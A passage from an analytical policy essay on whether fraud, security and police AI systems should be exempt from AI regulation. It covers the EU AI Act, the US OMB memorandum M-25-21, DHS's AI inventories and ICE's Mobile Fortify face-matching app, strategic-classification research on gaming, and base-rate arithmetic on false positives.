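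When the Council announced the final deal in December 2023, it said police needed to keep their ability to use AI in vital work and to protect confidential operational data. The Act describes such data as information about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Statewatch complains that the Act doesn't specify who decides what qualifies. Carme Artigas, the Spanish official who represented the governments, said the law kept "an extremely delicate balance" between encouraging AI and respecting fundamental rights.

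### The American rules for federal agencies

The United States relies more on agencies to oversee their own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules. Vought issued this memorandum, known as M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards described below.

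The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that many police uses are high-impact, including facial recognition, crime forecasting, social media monitoring and tracking vehicles in public. It presumes the same of AI that detects fraud in government services.

An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who didn't work on the system must review the assessment. The agency then has to monitor the system for harm, train the staff who use it, maintain human oversight and accept feedback from the public. People affected by a decision must be able to get a prompt human review and to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and had to stop using any high-impact system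 that fell short.

An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in three ways:

- **A waiver.** The agency's chief AI officer can lift a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.
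- **A pilot.** A trial is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should apply the safeguards where practicable.
- **A finding that the system isn't high-impact.** An official can decide that a system in one of the presumed categories doesn't meet the definition. The agency must record the reasons, give them to OMB on request and normally publish a summary.

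The second ground for a waiver doesn't mention the people affected, so an officer could grant one because a safeguard hinders an important operation. But a waiver does leave a record outside the agency. Agencies must publish summaries of waivers and findings, but not of pilots. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person who never got an appeal can't sue under the memorandum alone.

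### Homeland Security's two inventories

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The list from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is especially revealing because the department includes both Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the list DHS published in January 2026 contained more than 200 active uses, nearly 37% more than in July 2025.

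DHS classified 51 of them as high-impact. It put another 46 in categories presumed to be high-impact but decided they didn't qualify, usually because the tool only supported a decision. One of these was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only addresses, which aren't a principal basis for any decision. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, and an agency could say the same of almost any tool that gives leads to a human officer.

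DHS published a revised list in July, more than three months after the April deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the list filled in most of the missing safeguard entries for high-impact uses. In the meantime, the public couldn't check whether tools with missing entries were still in use. The tools didn't necessarily run without safeguards during those months, since DHS could have finished the work by April and published it later. DHS didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment before the article came out.

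Some entries became less informative. CBP had classified its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. The July list downgraded the tool without giving a reason and omitted those descriptions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". DHS did give a reason for downgrading another tool, which searches data on visa applicants, saying it only offered an advanced search.

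ICE moved its licence-plate reader, "License Plate Capture and Analysis", back to the pilot stage, again without explanation. According to the list, the tool became operational in September 2025, so it had been running for about ten months. A pilot can skip the safeguards only if it is limited in scale and duration, and the entry doesn't show that this one is. ICE also deleted every safeguard entry for the tool from the public list. Those entries had all read "in-progress", so none recorded a completed test.

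The agencies also made improvements. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, reclassified one screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process wasn't applicable. ICE gave a full account of a translation tool for immigration interviews, but disclosed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public list showed it in use. It also retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

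### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP agents use to identify people. An agent points the phone's camera at someone's face or photographs their fingerprints, and the app compares the image with government records. CBP had previously done this matching mainly at airports and border crossings. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* describes a leaked email in which ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on people whose identity they didn't know.

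A search like this can fail by returning a stranger's record, which is a false positive, or by finding nothing. An agent can't conclude from an empty result that someone is in the country unlawfully, because a citizen may have no record in the databases the app searches.

Agents began using the app in May 2025, and the public learned of it from the news site 404 Media that June. DHS classifies the app as high-impact. By January 2026, agents had been using it for about eight months, but FedScoop reported that that month's inventory showed ICE hadn't finished the impact assessment, identified the app's potential effects or completed its plans for monitoring harm. ICE also had no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal. It still had until April to comply with M-25-21, although the memorandum also calls for an impact assessment before deployment.

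The best-known error by ICE's facial recognition app happened in Oregon in 2025. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony it obtained in which a CBP official described scanning a woman whom agents had detained in an immigration raid. The app returned two different names, and both were wrong. This is an official's account rather than a court's finding, but at least one name must have been wrong if the app gave two for the same woman. One case can't show how often the app fails.

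ICE told lawmakers that a match in the app is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media. If agents followed that instruction, they would disregard a wrongly matched American's best evidence, and in January there was no appeal process to correct the mistake.

In February 2026, a judge ruled that other arrests in Oregon involving the app were unlawful. The judge also restricted warrantless arrests in the state. ICE had detained farm workers without a warrant. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes footage in which an agent appears to scan a detained worker's face, and an agent later says that "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him". As Truthout describes it, the ruling was about the arrests and not the app's accuracy.

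Two lawsuits have challenged the scanning more directly, but neither has led to a finding against it. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operations, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) includes claims about a "Biometric Scanning Policy". According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, the state alleges that DHS keeps everything it collects through Mobile Fortify for 15 years, including data about US citizens. The state also accuses DHS of rolling back a 2023 directive that set department-wide rules for facial recognition.

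DHS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and the complaint stated no valid legal claim. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it, as Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reported on 1 December. She ruled that the state and city had sued too late and hadn't shown standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own. The decision leaves open whether the scanning is lawful, and the state and city have until 1 February to file again.

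The other case concerns people who watch immigration agents at work. In July 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and three US citizens sued DHS in California over allegations that remain unproven. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that agents recorded peaceful observers with face-scanning apps, licence-plate readers and phone cameras, and that the department stored the information and used it to retaliate, for example by cancelling people's membership of programmes that speed up airport screening. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent got out of his car and told her that he had "facial recognition".

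The outcome may depend on an exception in the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and protest, unless the records are "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". If the court reads that phrase broadly, DHS could treat a person who films an arrest as part of the operation, even if the person did nothing to obstruct it.

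ICE is extending facial recognition to other police forces. In June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give an app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local police already had access to such an ICE app that month. M-25-21 covers AI that federal agencies develop, so ICE would still have to test and monitor an app it built. But the memorandum puts no duties on a county sheriff, so it wouldn't require a sheriff who scans a driver's face at a traffic stop to offer an appeal.

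## The argument for exemption, tested premise by premise

Lawmakers rarely give a full argument for exempting fraud, security and police systems. Their reasons appear piecemeal in recitals, consultation responses and court filings. The strongest version has five premises:

1. Some of the people a system assesses change their behaviour to defeat it.
2. Disclosure, notice and opt-outs help them do so.
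3. Procedure takes time, and the harm continues in the meantime.
4. A flag only starts an inquiry, so a mistake costs an innocent person little.
5. Other laws already protect people against serious mistakes.

The conclusion is that these systems should have lighter duties than comparable AI.

The argument can persuade someone who cares as much about assessed people as about operators. Honest customers pay for fraud through higher prices, and honest taxpayers pay for it through taxes. If a duty helps thieves more than it helps people the system wrongly flags, innocent people as a whole lose from it. But that is a claim about harms and benefits, so each premise has to hold for the particular system and duty.

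### Whether people adapt

Spammers adapt, and operators do better when they plan for it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, tested this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending it. A classifier that allowed for such changes beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only slightly. Hardt and colleagues modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them, but they checked that the result held despite errors in their estimates.

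Adversaries differ in skill, however. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) quotes the legal scholar William Stuntz, who called law enforcement "a game of cat and mouse" and thought the government usually wins easily. He argued for secrecy because of terrorists, whom he considered smart and motivated enough to use any information they could get. A secrecy rule written for terrorists may be a poor fit for less skilled adversaries, such as people who lie about their rent.

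People also adapt to systems that have no exemption. Credit bureaus have long said that borrowers would game their scores if they knew the formula, yet the EU classes credit scoring as high-risk. A defender of the exemptions can fairly reply that a thief gains from a card-fraud system only by defeating it, while most borrowers want a loan they can repay. The premise is true of most adversarial-use systems, but it doesn't show which duties would make the adaptation worse.

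### Gaming as a calculation

The argument for exemption depends mostly on the claim that openness helps evaders. Hardt and colleagues offer the standard way to analyse this claim, known as strategic classification. In this model, the operator first publishes a rule. Each person sees the rule and may then spend money or effort to change their features before the system assesses them.

Let $x$ be a person's true features and $y$ the features they could show instead. The rule $f(y)$ equals 1 if it accepts the person and −1 if it rejects them, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. The person chooses whatever gives the best result after the cost:

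$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr]$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so a person facing rejection changes their features only if that costs less than 2. The operator anticipates this and picks the rule that will be right most often after everyone has responded:

$$\max_{f}\ \Pr\bigl[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\bigr]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the correct answer for the person's true features, whatever features they end up showing.

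Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims and checks those that score 60 or more for fraud risk. Forty claims come from evaders, of whom 20 have true scores between 60 and 69 and 20 have higher ones. Among the honest claimants, 200 score 60 or more and 300 score between 50 and 59. An evader can lower a score by 10 points, but lowering it further would cost more than the fraud is worth.

| Situation | Evaders checked | Honest claimants checked |
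|---|---|---|
| Threshold 60, nobody adapts | 40 | 200 |
| Threshold 60, evaders adapt | 20 | 200 |
| Threshold 50, evaders adapt | 40 | 500 |

Once evaders learn the threshold, those with true scores in the sixties get under it. The agency responds by lowering the threshold to 50. An evader with a true score of 65 can still get down to 55, but that is no longer low enough. The agency catches all 40 evaders again, but it also investigates 300 more honest people, or 15 for each extra evader it catches.

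### Who pays when the operator adapts

The example assumes that honest claimants do nothing. If those with scores in the fifties could lower them as easily as the evaders can, they would avoid the check, but they would still bear the burden of spending time or money to do so. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that when an institution makes its classifier more robust to gaming, the gap widens between the burden a disadvantaged group bears to get through and the burden an advantaged group bears. A claimant with a good adviser may know how to present irregular earnings so that they don't look suspicious, while a claimant without one gets investigated.

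This is the best argument for secrecy. If the agency could hide the threshold completely, it could leave the threshold at 60, and the 300 honest claimants who score in the fifties would not be investigated. Secrecy would then protect innocent people as well as the agency's budget.

This result depends on a simplifying assumption about costs, though. Hardt and colleagues assume that the cost of a change splits into two parts, one that depends on where a person starts and one that depends on where they end up. Under that assumption, the best rule is always a threshold. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement", because real costs can depend on the particular change and not just on its start and end.

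The operator must also know how hard it is for people to game the system. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops that assumption, so the operator has to try out rules and learn from how people respond. A wrong guess can harm honest people. Suppose evaders could lower their scores by only five points. A threshold of 55 would then catch all 40 of them, and an agency that lowered it to 50 would investigate honest claimants in the low fifties without catching any more evaders. The operator therefore needs evidence of how much gaming occurs, which it can get only by testing its system.

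Hardt and colleagues hoped their model would produce classifiers that work about as well when public as secret ones do. They didn't intend it as a defence of secrecy, although they accepted that some systems might need it. They called secrecy "not a robust solution" in general, because details leak and outsiders can often learn a rule by watching its decisions.

### Four conditions for harmful gaming

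Cofone and Strandburg ask what a person would need in order to exploit a particular piece of information. In their 2019 article they conclude that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The system relies on weak proxies, which are only loosely tied to what the operator wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
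- Changing those features, alone and in combination, is worth the cost.
- The change improves a person's result without making them more deserving of it.

Strong proxies are hard to game because it is usually difficult to have the proxy without the thing it represents. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg describe an exception, a hideout that only gang members use. Being seen there is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching. The gang can then move or invite outsiders to parties there.

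Some information never meets the conditions, whatever the system. A claimant can't change what a model was trained to predict, so disclosing it doesn't help anyone evade detection. For example, if the British benefits department explained that its advances model is trained on staff refusals rather than proven fraud, critics could question that choice without fraudsters gaining anything they could exploit.

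**A tax-audit model** meets the conditions in part. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a secret formula to help choose which returns to audit, and it doesn't tell taxpayers their scores. A taxpayer can change the deductions on a return but not the wages that an employer reports separately. If the agency published the exact size at which a deduction looks suspicious, a cheat could claim slightly less and still get away with most of the fraud. The agency therefore has a good reason to hide exact weights and cutoffs, but a much weaker reason to hide which outside records it uses.

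The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt raised a different worry about tax, that if people learn auditors concentrate on certain groups, everyone else may cheat more without having to disguise anything. Disclosing audit priorities does carry this risk, but an agency can reduce it by auditing some of the remaining returns at random.

**A stolen-card detector** meets all four conditions for much of what it measures. A thief chooses the shop, the time and the amount. If a bank published a limit of €200 below which it rarely blocks payments, thieves would spend €190 at a time. This change would take little effort and leave them just as guilty. Banks therefore have a strong case for hiding such limits and changing them often, but they have less reason to refuse an explanation to the woman at the hotel. Her bank could first confirm her identity through its app, so that it doesn't give the explanation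 to a thief holding her card.

A face-matching tool usually fails the second condition, because people can't easily change their faces and don't need inside information to think of covering them. Knowing the camera locations, the watchlist, or enough technical detail to design a disguise against that particular software could help a wanted person avoid the system. Knowing the share of innocent passers-by whom the tool wrongly matches would not help that person avoid it.

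Some of the 17 fields that the benefits department withheld from its public record may not pass the same test. A claimant can't do anything with a model's version number, though the model's name might matter if it identified a product that an evader could buy and experiment with. Withholding how often the department uses the tool is easier to defend, since an evader might want to know the odds of being screened.

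Opt-outs work differently because an evader can use one without knowing how the system detects fraud. A fraudster will decline automated screening, so an unconditional opt-out could defeat the system. The harm is much smaller if a competent person checks those who opt out. General notice that an agency screens claims reveals little and may deter some fraud. Telling a suspect about an active investigation can give them time to destroy evidence, but that is a reason to delay the notice until the risk has passed.

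### When openness helps the operator

In some models, an operator can even gain from openness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, modelled an employer that pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented workers. The employer looks at two features of each worker. One is causal, so improving it makes the worker more productive, and talented workers can improve it more easily. The other only correlates with talent, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort once they know what it is.

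When the employer keeps its algorithm secret, talented workers can rely partly on the correlational feature to stand out. Publishing the algorithm ends that advantage, because less talented workers copy the feature. Talented workers then have to invest more in the causal feature. If this investment costs them much less than it costs less talented workers, only they make it, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If the cost difference is small, both groups invest and the employer hires both, which still benefits the employer if the extra skill is valuable enough.

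The workers are often worse off, because they bear the cost of the extra investment. Wang and colleagues found that workers prefer secrecy in most cases where the employer prefers openness.

Only part of this result applies to fraud detection. Honest taxpayers can keep receipts more easily than cheats can forge them, so disclosing that receipts matter might separate the two groups. But keeping receipts doesn't make anyone more honest in the way that training makes a worker more skilled, so there is no productivity gain, and honest taxpayers have more paperwork. The result refutes the claim that openness always hurts operators, but it doesn't show that a bank should publish its fraud rules.

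*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) examines what happens when people don't know a classifier's rule and respond to their best guess at it. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error of a secret classifier compared with a transparent one. As Cofone and Strandburg note, openness can improve accuracy in this setting. The operator has designed its classifier for people who respond predictably, and secrecy makes their responses less predictable. The result assumes that the operator has already built a classifier robust to gaming, so it is less reassuring for an agency whose old system was never designed for publication.

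### What officials fear

There is less evidence from people who run such systems than there is theory. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports on interviews with 27 people who worked on public-sector machine learning in five countries. The head of analytics at one tax agency was willing to tell the public which sectors and sizes of business the agency was modelling for fraud, but worried that publishing the model's weights would make it less useful. This distinction is close to the one made by the four conditions.

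A contractor who built predictive policing software said that criminal gangs might send nine "guinea pigs" through a passport application process, accepting that those nine could be arrested, to find a route that worked for the tenth.

Another tax agency worried that its own auditors would investigate risk indicators instead of the business, so it told them what the model was looking for and in which kinds of business, but not the individual indicators. An interviewee at the agency also pointed out that auditors whose pay depends on the fraud they uncover might let a case grow before reporting it. Secrecy from the public doesn't address either problem. To address them, an agency has to supervise its auditors and keep records of what they do.

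Veale found that most of these concerns were "pre-emptive, rather than based on experience". The interviews show that officials had adopted secrecy mostly as a precaution. Because the interviews date from 2016 and used an informal sample, they can't show how common gaming is today.

### Cheap probing with AI

AI tools that generate and test many variations of a claim or payment weaken secrecy as a defence. Suppose a system blocks payments above a hidden limit, which is one of 128 possible amounts. A thief can find the limit in seven attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time and discarding the half that the result rules out.

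Real systems combine many features, which makes the search much longer. Cofone and Strandburg relied on this in 2019 when they argued that complexity makes gaming difficult, because people can't easily understand how the features interact and would have to coordinate changes to several at once. But software is good at searching through combinations. An evader with a capable AI tool doesn't need to understand the rule if the tool can find a version of the claim that gets through.

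Each attempt still takes time or resources, and the amount varies greatly between systems. A spammer can send thousands of test messages almost for free and quickly see which ones arrive. A card thief uses up stolen numbers. Someone testing a benefits system needs a plausible identity for every claim, and someone testing a tax model may wait a year or more to learn whether an audit is coming. Operators can make testing harder by limiting attempts, delaying feedback and adding random checks. The control group in the British benefits department's reviews also makes testing harder, because a claimant who faces a review can't be sure that the model caused it.

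Secrecy is therefore least useful against the organised evaders whom its defenders fear most, because they have the resources to probe the system. It still stops casual fraudsters, who would use a published threshold but won't make the effort to discover a hidden one. Honest people rarely probe, so they don't learn how the system works, even though a professional fraudster may understand it quite well.

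### Whether procedure costs too much time

Some harms happen quickly. A thief can empty an account in minutes, an intruder can copy a database overnight, and police looking for an abducted child can't wait a week for a committee. If regulation requires an extra step after a system flags a threat and before anyone can respond, the delay can make such harm worse.

Most of the duties on high-risk AI don't delay the response to a threat. Developers test and document a system before anyone uses it, logs record events automatically while it runs, and explanations and appeals come after the decision. None of these would have made the hotel guest's bank slower to stop a real thief. Where a duty would cause a delay, lawmakers can change its timing. The AI Act lets police begin an urgent live face search and ask for approval within 24 hours, so they still need an independent decision but don't have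 to wait for it before starting.

A defender of the exemption can answer that delay also matters before deployment. Fraudsters change tactics constantly, so a bank that had to repeat a long assessment for every update would always be using outdated defences. This objection has some force against slow external approval but less against testing itself, because an operator that updates a model without measuring the effect can't know whether the new version catches more fraud or only flags more people. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the AI Act also lets the provider describe planned changes in the first assessment, and those changes don't require another one.

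### Whether a flag is only a first step

A rough screening tool can be reasonable if a careful check follows. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a low-quality proxy may suit a "first cut" when its mistakes cost less than a better proxy would. The Universal Credit advances model is a good example, since a flag leads to a staff review and usually a short delay.

The premise fails when the flag itself triggers the harm. The bank's program declined the hotel payment without an inquiry, and an account freeze can stop someone paying rent during one. The premise also fails if reviewers defer to the system. ICE told lawmakers that its agents should trust a face match over a birth certificate, which treats a lead as a conclusion. The burden of even a minor check adds up when most of the people checked are innocent, as they often are when fraud is rare.

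Defenders can reply that the law should regulate the consequences of a flag instead of the model, for example by limiting how long a bank may freeze an account. Such limits would help, but nobody can set them sensibly without knowing how many flags are wrong, how long the checks take and what happens to people in the meantime. An operator that claims its errors do little harm needs records of these things to support the claim, so it can't consistently ask to be excused from keeping them.

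An operator that excuses poor accuracy because the tool is only a first cut also weakens its case for keeping the details secret. Cofone and Strandburg argue that when a system makes many mistakes in both directions, there is little reason to suppose that people who learn how it works will do more harm than good. Some guilty people will use the information to escape detection, but many innocent people will use it to avoid being wrongly flagged.

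### Whether other laws fill the gap

Exempt systems are still subject to other laws, such as the data protection and equality laws that could help a European customer whose account has been frozen. Duplicate duties cost money, and operators may reasonably ask why they should document the same thing twice.

But many of the other laws contain their own exceptions for the same kinds of work. Exemption 7(E) of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques, as well as guidelines whose release could help people evade the law. Law enforcement agencies have made similar arguments in court. Cofone and Strandburg describe how New York police resisted handing over data on their stop-and-frisk searches, objecting that the data would reveal where and how often officers stopped people. An FBI official argued in an affidavit that even discussing the bureau's phone-tracking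 devices in court would help criminals develop countermeasures. If lawmakers exempt a system from AI law because they expect information law to cover it, the system may turn out to be exempt from information law too.

The remaining protections mostly depend on complaints. To complain, a person has to discover that a system flagged them, suspect an error and find evidence of it. A right to complain can't replace a duty to measure the system's errors, because no complainant can see their overall pattern.

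Lawmakers could close these gaps by amending the other laws instead of AI law, which would work just as well if the amendments required the same testing and records. Until they do, the premise supports removing a duty from AI law only where another law already imposes an equivalent one.

### Operators as agents of the public

Operators supply most of the evidence for all five premises and benefit from the conclusion. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) analyse this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts on behalf of another who can't fully observe the work. They treat the public as the principal. A benefits agency is an obvious agent because it uses powers the public has delegated to it. They also treat private firms as agents in areas such as credit, housing and employment, where the law requires businesses to serve public goals such as preventing discrimination.

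The interests of agent and principal can diverge when an operator designs or buys a system. The operator may choose a cheap proxy whose errors harm other people, and it may work hardest on the errors that attract blame. Police who buy software to predict crime will complain if it misses a burglary, but they have less reason to complain when it sends a patrol to the wrong street, where the residents don't choose the software.

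The interests diverge again over disclosure. It exposes the operator to extra work, embarrassment and possibly lawsuits, while most of the benefits go to other people. The operator is therefore likely to exaggerate the risk of gaming, even if its staff sincerely believe in it. That risk is also a convenient excuse for hiding a weak proxy, which is both easier to game and more embarrassing to reveal. The operator could often improve the proxy instead, which would reduce both gaming and errors.

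If a system already misses many guilty people and its operator has done little about it, the operator's claim that disclosure would let a few more escape deserves suspicion. The claim is more plausible from an operator that has worked to keep misses low, although a system may miss few guilty people because it flags many innocent ones.

Banks bear some fraud losses, so they have a commercial reason to build systems that catch thieves. They have less reason to avoid false positives, which mostly harm customers and merchants. It is also debatable how far a private company should count as an agent of the public, and Cofone and Strandburg don't try to settle the limits of its duties.

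The objection shows that operators have a motive to overstate the danger, but it doesn't prove that any particular warning is false. Cofone and Strandburg themselves accept that keeping a rule secret, when people could game it if it were revealed, is sometimes the best that society can reasonably achieve. An operator that wants to withhold something should therefore have to explain who could use it, what they would change and why a better proxy wouldn't solve the problem. Someone other than the operator should judge the answer.

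### Which duties the argument can remove

The premises support different exemptions, and some duties fall outside all of them.

| Duty | Premise that could justify relief | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Telling assessed people about thresholds, weights or features they can change | Disclosure helps evaders | Withholding those details if all four gaming conditions hold |
| Offering an opt-out | Opt-outs help evaders | Refusing it, or sending the person to a human check |
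| Notifying a suspect | Notice helps evaders | Delaying notice while it could harm an investigation |
| Getting approval or a second opinion before acting | Procedure costs time | Moving the review to afterwards in an emergency |
| Testing accuracy and checking for bias | None | No exemption |
| Keeping records | None | No exemption |
| Opening the system to confidential inspection | None | Security rules for inspectors |

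A bank can test a fraud model internally without revealing anything to thieves. Testing doesn't delay the response to a theft either, since the bank can test before deployment and on past cases afterwards. The claim that errors do little harm can't justify removing the duty to test, because only testing can establish whether it is true. Testing costs money, but so does testing a credit model. If lawmakers think it costs too much for small operators, they have a reason to relax the duty for small operators of every kind.

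Bias checks require an operator to compare errors between groups, which may mean handling sensitive data about ethnicity or health. That raises a privacy problem unrelated to adversaries. The results are also of little use to people trying to evade detection. A young man who learned that a fraud model wrongly flagged young men more often than older women couldn't move himself into the other group, although a gang might recruit older women.

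Records matter more when the operator keeps other things secret. If a bank is allowed to withhold its reasons from a customer, a log of what the system did and who reviewed it may be the only way for a regulator or court to reconstruct a mistake. The log can stay inside the bank until a regulator or court needs it.

Confidential inspection is the hardest of these duties to defend without qualification, since every additional person who sees a system could leak its details, a particular concern for police and intelligence agencies. But operators already trust employees and software suppliers with the same information, and courts handle sensitive police evidence when deciding whether to issue a warrant. The risk of leaks justifies vetting inspectors and controlling what they take away, but not doing without inspectors altogether.

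The need to keep secrets from fraudsters doesn't explain the EU's fraud exception, because most of the duties it removes are internal. The exception does free a lender from telling a borrower how a fraud tool affected a decision, and the premise about disclosure could sometimes support that. Lawmakers might defend the exception on other grounds, for example that financial regulators already supervise banks' models.

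The Act's rules for police come closer to what the argument supports, because they keep most of the internal duties and hide the database entries from the public but not from supervisors. But the argument doesn't justify leaving a system's data and operating logic out of the supervisors' entries. It also doesn't justify letting lawmakers drop the two-person check on a face match even when there is no emergency, since a second officer's check gives the suspect no information.

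## False positives and the people they harm

The case for exempting fraud and security systems rests on the assumption that a wrong flag does little harm to an innocent person. The harm depends on how many flags are wrong and on what the operator does to people before it discovers the mistake. When fraud is rare, even a system that seldom makes mistakes can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

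### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a benefits agency screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraud and has a false positive rate of 5%. It therefore flags 16,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 of the 980,000 honest ones. Its precision is about 25%, meaning that about three in four of the 65,000 flagged claims are honest.

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of fraud that the system catches and $f$ the false positive rate, then:

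$$\text{precision} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

Now suppose the agency uses the same system on another benefit, where only 0.1% of claims are fraudulent. It catches 800 of the 1,000 frauds and flags 49,950 honest claims. Precision falls to about 1.6%, with more than 60 innocent people flagged for every fraudster caught. A supplier who tested the system on a sample that was half fraud would report a precision of 94%.

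Human review helps less than one might expect. If reviewers correct 80% of the wrong flags in the first case, the agency still penalises 9,800 innocent people. Even if the reviewers uphold every correct flag, 38% of the people the agency penalises are innocent.

Knowing that a system is "99% accurate" reveals little about how many of the people it flags are honest. Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system gets right, and most cases are honest. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate if 2% of claims were fraudulent, and 99.9% accurate if 0.1% were. At the 2% rate, the agency's system is only 94.7% accurate, so by this measure it is worse than having no system, even though it catches 16,000 fraudulent claims. Sometimes "99% accurate" means that a system catches 99% of fraud and clears 99% of honest people. If 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, even this much better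 system would be wrong about ten of every eleven people it flagged.

### What a wrong flag can cost

The mildest harm of a false positive is delay. A frozen account or a suspended benefit is worse because it takes away money that people had already planned to spend. Returning the money later doesn't undo a missed rent payment or the interest on an emergency loan. Debt is worse still, because an agency that decides its past payments were fraudulent can demand them back with penalties, leaving people poorer than if they had never claimed.

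A false match can also lead police to arrest the wrong person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home because face recognition software had wrongly linked his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on video. They held him for about 30 hours. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

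Stigma can outlast the original decision if the operator stores or shares the suspicion. The Dutch tax administration kept a list of about 270,000 people it associated with possible fraud. The country's data protection regulator fined the administration €3.7 million in 2022, partly because officials had used the list to treat people as fraudsters without proper grounds.

People also have to prove their innocence, sometimes without knowing what they are accused of. The woman whose bank froze her account over a gift from her sister could send a letter from her sister, but only if she knew the gift was the problem.

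An operator that counts every false positive as one error treats a day's delay as equal to a night in a cell, so precision alone can't show whether a threshold is reasonable.

### Secret reports and unexplained closures

Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities and may not tell the customer. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act bars a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious-activity report. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for bank staff to reveal a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation.

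These bans exist for good reasons. A launderer who learned of a report could move the money, destroy records or leave the country, and might retaliate against the employee who made it. Secrecy also gives innocent customers some protection, because a report records an untested suspicion.

The bans allow a bank to explain why it closed an account for reasons unrelated to a report. But if a bank explained every closure except those connected with a report, customers who got no explanation could infer that they had been reported. A bank's safest course is therefore to explain very little to anyone. British rules that took effect in April 2026 require 90 days' notice and specific reasons when a bank closes a newly opened account, but they make exceptions for suspected serious crime and for explanations that would break the law. Those exceptions leave some customers without an explanation, including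 those wrongly suspected of laundering.

Banks also have strong incentives to report too much. American law protects them from customers' lawsuits over these reports, but failing to control money laundering can bring large penalties. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion for such failures. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year. A bank that files several reports about one customer may close the account as a precaution, and the customer can't correct a misunderstanding because the bank isn't allowed to disclose the reports.

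The argument for secrecy supports the British ban better than the American one, because the British ban applies only when disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. The American ban has no such condition and no end date. Even in Britain, a bank rarely learns when an investigation has finished, so it has little reason to risk an explanation later.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most recipients have to live in the United Kingdom, but HMRC had no reliable way to find those who had moved abroad without telling it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them using travel records.

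The method was data matching, with no machine learning. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared claimants with airline passenger data and sent HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff then decided whether to suspend payments. The data had known gaps. Airlines submit it before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like emigration. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry also seemed never to have returned.

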